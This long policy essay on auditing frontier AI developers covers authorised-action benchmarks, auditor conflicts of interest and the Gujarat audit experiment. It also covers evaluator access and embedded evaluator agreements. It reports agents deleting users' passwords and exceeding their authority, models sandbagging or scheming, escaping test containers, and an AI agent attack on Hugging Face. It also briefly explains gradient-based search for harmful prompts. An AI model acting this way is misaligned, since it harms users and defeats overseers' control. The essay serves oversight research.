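A is the set of actions the user authorised, explicitly or implicitly. W(x) is whatever the action changes, R(x) is whatever it reads, and S is a list of sensitive places, such as stored passwords, that the tester draws up in advance. In words, an unauthorised action is a violation if it changes something or reads something sensitive. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing some junk, two project files and the only copy of a set of passwords. Deleting the junk is fine, but deleting the passwords is a violation, and three of the four products tested deleted them.

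The definition treats all violations alike, so the auditor also needs severity grades. The following scale is one possibility:

| Grade | What the agent did without permission | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Changed something that the user can easily restore | Renamed a project file |
| Serious | Read sensitive data or made a change that is hard to undo | Read bank records to plan a travel budget |
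| Critical | Destroyed something irreplaceable or leaked a secret | Deleted the only copy of the passwords |

The scenarios have to separate careful agents from careless ones. Qu and colleagues ran each candidate scenario with scripted cautious, moderate and reckless agents, and kept it only if the cautious agent committed fewer violations than the reckless one. They kept 500 scenarios, all of which an agent could complete without breaking the rules. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by exceeding its authority. Eight models did so in 13% to 66% of runs. Those rates measure behavior when the incentive to break the rules is strongest, so they probably overstate violations in ordinary work. An auditor could include both kinds of scenario and report them separately.

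An agent's violation rate can also depend on whether its instructions say what it is allowed to do. In 76 of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, removing that statement raised one model's violation rate from 0% to 17.1%. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where other features also varied. Real users seldom list everything an agent must not do, so most test scenarios should leave the limits unstated.

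The grading rule should cover more than whether the agent finished the task. Caldwell and colleagues' automatic check caught 227 violations, because an agent could finish their tasks only by breaking the rules. An AI judge that read the full record of each run flagged another 331. The judge had to cite the action, the limit it crossed and the reason, so a person could check the verdict. An expert who reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions found that it had missed no violations, but that 14 of the 50 runs it had flagged contained none. A sensible rule would therefore have the AI judge screen every run and a person confirm each violation. The auditor should also settle the wording of the judge's instructions in advance, because *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning altered some verdicts even in clear cases.

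Finally, the auditor needs a threshold. For example, a system could fail if it commits any critical violation or if more than 1% of its runs contain a violation of any grade, provided there are enough runs to support those figures. It should also have to complete a reasonable share of the tasks, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would pass. A 1% limit would be demanding. When Qu and colleagues tested three models in each of four products, only one of the twelve combinations had a violation rate below 1%.

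Two reasonable auditors could still apply this criterion differently if they disagree about what the user implicitly authorised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counts it as overreach when an agent phones an airport without being asked to, but some travellers would expect a good assistant to make that call. When five people independently reviewed 100 runs for Caldwell and colleagues' benchmark, all five agreed on only 68. Listing the forbidden actions for each scenario beforehand would reduce such disputes, but would also make the auditor's own view of good service part of the standard.

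The auditors might also disagree about failed attempts. If an agent tries to open a private file and a permission check stops it, nothing has changed and the agent has read nothing, so the attempt is not a violation under Qu and colleagues' definition. Caldwell and colleagues do count it, because the agent took the forbidden step. The better answer depends on whether the audit is of the model or the whole system. A blocked attempt is evidence that the model tends to take forbidden steps, but also that the system's controls work. An auditor could report blocked attempts separately and count them only against the model.

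### When a company writes its own rules

An audit against a company's own rules can reward the company for having weak ones, which are easier to follow. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that developers rely mostly on their own employees to write these behaviour documents, with some outside consultation. Chan worries that pressure to publish compliance scores would lead developers to make difficult rules vaguer or leave them out.

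The choice of document can affect a model's score considerably. Rhodes and Singer tested three models from Google and Meta against Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The models had no connection with either document, yet all three scored between 8 and 12 percentage points higher on the constitution. It was evidently easier to satisfy in this test, though that does not make it a worse document. Ahmed and colleagues found a gap of only about 6 points between Anthropic and OpenAI. They used earlier versions of the documents, but a difference in difficulty this large could produce the whole gap. Scores against different documents are therefore a poor basis for ranking companies.

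Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company against its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice, and to be free to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. The company would then have to meet an outside minimum, regardless of what it had promised. For the authorised-task criterion, the minimum might be that no agent commits a critical violation in a shared set of scenarios. If the company promised more, the auditor would hold it to that promise as well.

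This answers the objection in principle, but somebody still has to write the minimum standards. The statutes Rhodes and Singer examined contain few rules that an auditor could test directly on a model, and the main technical standards set no limit on how often an agent may exceed its authority. Until better standards exist, auditors can at least expose weak rules by reporting as a defect any rule too vague to test, and by listing the promises a developer has removed or softened since the last audit.

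## Choosing and paying an independent auditor

If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports that the developer has weakened its promises may lose its next contract. Most third-party auditing has this conflict of interest. In every market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. Their paper, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested what happens when somebody else does the hiring.

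### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Suppose a developer can choose between a strict audit firm, which failed its last client, and a lenient one, which has never failed anybody. The developer can get a favourable report by hiring the lenient firm, without having to offer a bribe or ask for the result it wants. If other developers do the same, the strict firm must relax its standards or lose its business. The lenient firm can also charge less, because it has no reason to pay for thorough testing if it will pass the client anyway.

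Credit ratings provide some evidence of this pressure. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose.

A fee that stays the same whatever the auditor finds still leaves some pressure to report favourably. Brundage and colleagues support such fees, but point out that an auditor may still believe future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. An unpaid evaluator can have the same worry about access.

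### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently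 weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of almost equal size. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
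3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

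Each auditor's score was the mean of two averages, one of the gaps between the auditor's readings and the back-checks for water pollutants and the other of the same gaps for air pollutants. A score of zero meant that the readings matched the back-checks on average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

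Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The back-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors had a strong preference for readings just under the limit, which show compliance without looking suspiciously good:

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Usual system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
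| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, 29% of audit readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, although the particle readings show that some auditors were still skewing their results.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at factories under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than finding more honest auditors.

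The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of that drop reflects a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest factories made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because an honest report was likely to bring severe penalties only for the dirtiest factories. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

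Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

The result about incentives applies most readily to AI auditing. If the same firm reports honestly under one set of incentives and dishonestly under another, a careful search for trustworthy AI auditors won't be enough. The pollution result also suggests that accurate audits change behaviour only when somebody acts on them. Private AI evaluators cannot block a release, so even an excellent report may have little effect.

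The study is less helpful for deciding which reform to copy, because the researchers introduced the changes together and their sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if there were no back-checks, and auditors could still win work by being known as lenient if they weren't assigned at random. If an AI regime paid auditors from a central fund but let developers choose them, developers could still shop for lenient ones.

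Back-checks would be harder to do for AI than for chimney dust, which two technicians can measure with the same equipment and compare with a legal limit. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different results from the same model, as METR's two ways of scoring GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A bonus for agreeing with a second team might also discourage auditors from trying new methods. A more realistic approach is a narrower check, in which the developer keeps the tested checkpoint and a second team reruns a random sample of the tests to see whether the auditor reported them accurately.

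Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, with more capacity than the researchers needed. Frontier AI has far fewer suitable organisations, and each would need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client is expensive. For example, an outside body could appoint an AI auditor for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it.

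Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, and nothing comparable has come to light among the main AI evaluators. Their known problems are subtler. METR, for example, has left out some unflattering claims. A central fund wouldn't solve that problem, because METR depends on the companies for access, not fees.

### Who could pay

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The audited company | The money is available now | The auditor may lose a client by reporting bad news |
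| A fund that collects a levy from all developers | No developer can stop paying a critical auditor | Developers may try to influence whoever runs the fund |
| A regulator | The auditor works for the public | Budgets and findings may come under political pressure |
| Philanthropists | The auditor needs no commercial clients | Donors may have interests of their own or stop giving |
| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor misses an insured risk | They have little reason to pay for tests of risks they exclude |

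The easiest arrangement is for the company to pay its auditor. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither existed yet. In January, Brundage and colleagues had called for progress on alternatives to company payment by the end of 2026.

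If AI companies keep paying their auditors, each auditor can at least avoid relying too heavily on one client. Under rules in other fields, a client often counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt these limits would work for frontier AI because it has so few potential clients, and suggest the limit may need to be higher. Auditors could also stay below the limit by taking on other kinds of work.

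Insurers have the most direct financial reason to want an accurate report, but only about losses they have agreed to cover. They have asked governments to rule on whether policies may exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want a quick answer either way. Insurers are also poorly placed to pay for catastrophes, because the losses could exceed any policy's limit.

A levy comes closest to the Gujarat system, provided the fund that collects it or a regulator also chooses the auditor. Philanthropy can support evaluators until such a fund exists, but it is an uncertain basis for a permanent system that must cover every frontier developer.

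### Safeguards against other conflicts

An auditor's judgement may also suffer if the auditor owns shares in the company, wants a job there or has a close relationship with someone on its staff. Each of the usual safeguards addresses only some of these conflicts.

Disclosure lets readers decide how much to trust a report. AEF-1, the early standard for outside evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Those gaps are fixable, but disclosing a conflict does not necessarily stop false reporting. In Gujarat, false reports continued even though everybody knew that factories paid their auditors.

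Banning auditors from owning shares in the company they audit removes a conflict of interest that disclosure would only reveal. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold direct equity in the company, but would let other team members hold it if they disclose it. Many experts own such shares, and former employees of a private company may find them hard to sell quickly. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, is stricter. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and counts interests held through a spouse or dependant.

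Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, which reduces the temptation to please a future employer or go easy on former colleagues. But they also exclude recent employees, who may know where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring such people as subcontractors for narrow technical tasks. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. To discourage this, they suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

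Rotation limits how long an auditor can stay with one client. Gujarat had a three-year limit, but false reporting was still widespread, probably because factories also chose the next auditor. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, supported mandatory rotation for company auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation would be expensive in AI, because each new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

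Fixed terms of engagement give every auditor the same minimum access, independence and reporting duties. They prevent a developer from choosing whichever evaluator will accept the weakest contract. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends baseline terms. Fixed terms are the most practical safeguard to introduce first because they don't require more auditors.

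### The skills an audit team needs

Brundage and colleagues say auditors need expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, along with specialist knowledge of particular risks. For example, testing whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon requires biologists, and reviewing how executives approve a launch requires people who understand how companies make decisions.

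Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should include a counterpart for every role on the development team. If nobody on the audit team understands how engineers filter training data, the team can't properly judge the filtering. Few organisations could meet this standard alone. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that a lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

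The supply of such people appears to be small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred full-time independent evaluators, but many of them could not lead an audit of a whole company. The METR team that began working inside Anthropic in October had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An undated fundraising appeal for METR in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* describes hiring as the main constraint on METR's work and points to "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

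The shortage makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. It also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to testing models. They are probably right about the expertise, but the public has to rely on the audit and can reasonably ask for auditors with more distance from the companies they examine.

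According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. More money should eventually help, but at first new employers may mostly compete for the same experts.

### Non-profits, consulting firms and universities

METR has some of the strictest funding rules among non-profit evaluators. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it takes no company money and accepts no donations from employees of frontier companies. The companies do give it large amounts of free model access, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In its earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding.

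Transluce still accepts donations from AI company employees and publishes the amounts. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees another 6%. These gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. But 32% is more than twice the limit that other fields often set for a single client. An evaluator could hesitate to upset donors whose wealth depends on Anthropic's success, even though they are not Anthropic itself.

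Many of the non-profits share funders and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and found the same names recurring on their boards and elsewhere. Many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. These connections don't show that anybody changed a finding. METR has also published criticism of Anthropic, notably in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Still, evaluators with similar backgrounds and funders may overlook the same problems.

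Large consulting and accounting firms can hire faster and have long experience with confidential information. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work at Anthropic, including red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so it would probably stay within any limit on the share of income an auditor can receive from a single client.

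Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a greater concern. It is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes a plan to train 30,000 Accenture consultants to bring Claude into other companies, and a similar deal with OpenAI. A damaging report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, but a boundary between two departments would leave the parent company with the same interest in Claude's success. Replacing Accenture with a big accounting firm might not help, because Deloitte and PwC are also Anthropic partners.

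Academics can earn a living without winning audit contracts, so they can report bad news more easily. Universities also have specialists in subjects such as biology and law whom a small evaluator may not employ. But academics also have to teach and do research, and most universities have far less computing power than a frontier developer. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges checked the private auditors' readings at factories, and the rules barred the colleges from auditing those factories themselves. Academic teams could similarly rerun selected AI tests while a larger organisation does the main audit.

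### The risk of cultural capture

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with nearly the same access as its staff. Chiodo told Krywko that these evaluators would get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An auditor in this position may come to share the company's assumptions without meaning to protect it.

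Keeping auditors outside the company also limits what they can learn. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Chiodo agrees on the last point, arguing that a million documents are useless to auditors who can't talk to people. An evaluator who relied only on public information would have missed the training problem revealed in the 2025 sabotage review and much of the evidence behind METR's October 2026 assessment.

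An outside auditor may also have social ties to the companies it audits. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

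The Gujarat experiment is mildly encouraging because auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, so the experiment is weak evidence about auditors who spend months in the same office as the people they audit.

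Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors also work inside the companies they oversee, but they answer to a regulator that the company can't dismiss. An AI audit organisation could copy part of this arrangement by having staff embedded at the developer gather the evidence, while colleagues based elsewhere judge it and write the conclusions. The embedded staff would rotate every year or so. The organisation would keep its knowledge of the developer, and nobody would have to criticise people they work with every day.

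## What auditors must see and what they may publish

Working in the developer's office is of little use to auditors who can't open the files they need. A developer can show them a model's answers but withhold its reasoning or training data, or deny them access to the people who built it. The auditors' contract with the developer also determines how much of what they learn they may publish.

### What each kind of access can answer

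Each kind of access in this table lets an auditor answer a question that would otherwise come down to guesswork or the developer's word.

| Access | A question that requires it |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs | Does the released product refuse to write a phishing email? |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model fail a test on purpose? |
| Versions without safeguards | How much could the model help a terrorist who got past its filters? |
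| Weights | Could a thief retrain the model to remove its safety training? |
| Training data and logs | How often have the company's own agents exceeded their permissions? |
| Compute records | Has the developer left a large training run off its list? |
| Documents | Does the company tell the public what its staff tell its executives? |
| Staff | What worries the people who built the model that nobody has written down? |

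Auditors can rely on outputs alone when the reason for an answer doesn't matter. But a wrong answer to a chemistry question looks the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or is deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. A reasoning trace can sometimes separate the two. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), reading GPT-5's raw reasoning allowed outside testers to identify sandbagging or scheming they might otherwise have missed. Traces are weaker evidence if training has taught the model to hide its reasoning.

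When a model refuses a request, auditors also can't tell whether it could have answered. OpenAI therefore gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. The specialists tested it on their own biological scenarios and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert.

Auditors need a model's weights, or an interface that lets them retrain it, to find out what an attacker could turn it into. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI wanted to know whether retraining could make them dangerously capable in biology or hacking. Few other organisations had the infrastructure to test this, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review the method and results. Their comments changed the final procedure. But reviewers who don't do the retraining themselves have to trust that the developer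 tried hard enough to draw out dangerous capabilities.

Training data can show whether test questions leaked into the training set, and logs record what a system has already done. In a letter of 2 September 2026, US Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released its logs of several cybersecurity incidents. The letter also said the company had not disclosed how often in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised container, a restricted environment. New tests of the model could not show how often this had happened.

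Auditors can use compute records to detect an undeclared training run and to rule out explanations for changes in the pace of AI progress. When METR studied why Anthropic's models were improving faster, it used internal data on training compute to confidently rule out faster growth in compute as the cause.

Documents can reveal differences between a company's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up in research from AI, but put it below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic suspected this estimate was too high, but still thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers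 more. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much doubt it left out.

Staff know some things that no log records, such as which experiments they chose not to run. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments had once not seemed worth a day or two of coding, and that staff now tested far more ideas with AI's help.

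### Why outputs are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the technical argument for deeper access. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model might receive. Access to the weights lets them calculate which prompts are likely to cause trouble, instead of guessing as black-box testers must.

The calculation uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would alter another. Developers use them in training to adjust the weights, but a tester can apply the same method to the prompt. Suppose x is the prompt, represented as a list of numbers, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model responds with a harmful answer y. The tester computes:

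∇ₓ log p(y | x)

This gives the direction of change in x that most quickly makes the harmful answer more likely. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so the tester uses the gradient to pick promising word swaps and then tries them. A tester with the weights can also alter the network's internal signals directly, or briefly retrain it to see whether a capability that seemed absent comes back.

Black-box results can be misleading as well as incomplete. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, an outsider may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if the developer relaxes the filter or a thief runs the model without it. Asking the model for its reasons helps only a little, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer. A tester who finds a fault but not its cause can't easily tell whether the developer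 has fixed it or only blocked the prompt that exposed it.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. They conclude that auditors should state what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results properly.

The paper surveys methods, so it shows what deeper access makes possible rather than how many more faults an audit would find. A later experiment tested this more directly by having teams search for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Tools for interpreting a network's internals are immature, and a small team with one week before launch might learn more from reasoning traces than from weights. But an auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test, so the real objections to deeper access are its cost and the risk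 to the developer's secrets.

### Theft and trade secrets

Deeper access increases the risk that someone will steal the model's weights, or that a rival will learn how the developer trained the model and build something similar. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

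Developers can give auditors access to the weights and still reduce the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let auditors run calculations on a model without downloading it, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and legal agreements that penalise leaks. OpenAI gives embedded assessors company devices to use on site. It also vets the people an evaluator wants to send. This is reasonable for security, but it gives the company some influence over who examines it.

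Evaluators take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions don't remove the risk. Someone stole a METR key in March 2026, and in May attackers tried to get internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. The attackers failed, but METR (2026) called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

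The models themselves can cause a breach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Some cybersecurity tests use a version of the model with lowered safeguards to measure its full capability, so an evaluator who asks for that version also needs to be able to contain it.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an audit report has to contain some information to be useful. Some contracts have restricted much more than trade secrets. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work an evaluator produced by using them. Evaluators needed written approval to publish, and the contract's terms were also confidential. An evaluator who found that an unreleased model had deceived its testers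 would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to tell anybody. Another excerpt was less strict and ended confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

### The case for working inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development and committed the company to stronger assessment by outside evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. His pledge came after details emerged about an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

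Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses that attack to argue that outsiders usually test models too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the company's staff are using might also sabotage its successor. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model. It also says that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

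Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. An evaluator who first sees a model shortly before release can't prevent an accident that happened during training. A developer could send early checkpoints to an outside team through a secure connection, though, so early access doesn't necessarily require evaluators to work on site. The argument for being there in person is stronger when the auditor wants to know how the company operates.

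### The agreements of autumn 2026

The six METR staff whose access Anthropic announced on 15 October have company equipment and office space. They can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but EconoTimes reported that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

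OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the organisations have published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
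| Subject | Risks from the company's models | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A few models with raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

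The other two agreements are with METR and with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success, and can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

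Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that OpenAI had entered the agreements voluntarily. But the agreements don't give anyone employee-level access, and OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. To Mowshowitz this looked like a retreat, though one that might still lead to something better if the pilot went as hoped. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work for OpenAI rather than outside scrutiny.

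Transluce itself agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem able to speak to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

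OpenAI has a fair point about standards, and a pilot can reasonably start small, but the ban on publishing results about models that only employees use is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and these models are a large part of Apollo's reason for embedding evaluators. If Transluce finds a serious problem in one, it can tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report, but it can't tell the public.

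The agreements do let evaluators explain the limits of their work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can say which questions it couldn't assess and how redactions weakened its case. These disclosures make it harder for a company to present a narrow investigation as thorough, although they don't reveal the missing evidence.

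### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment shows what an evaluator can learn with unusually good access and how little of it may reach readers. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic and what that meant for risk. If each model helps build the next one, a company could produce much more powerful systems before outsiders assess the current ones.

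METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, and METR used them mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it still gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed. Most of the work came before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the assessment does not test that arrangement.

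Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared two rates:

acceleration = rate of improvement since October 2025 / earlier rate of improvement

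METR's main analysis gave an estimate of 1.9, meaning that one year brought nearly two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

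Anthropic then used its right to redact non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, including that the danger from the models it reviewed was low, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said that evidence could speed up other developers. Besides its usual statement about redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

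Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Relying on evidence that readers can't see

A reader of the assessment must trust that METR described the evidence honestly and interpreted it correctly. Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves.

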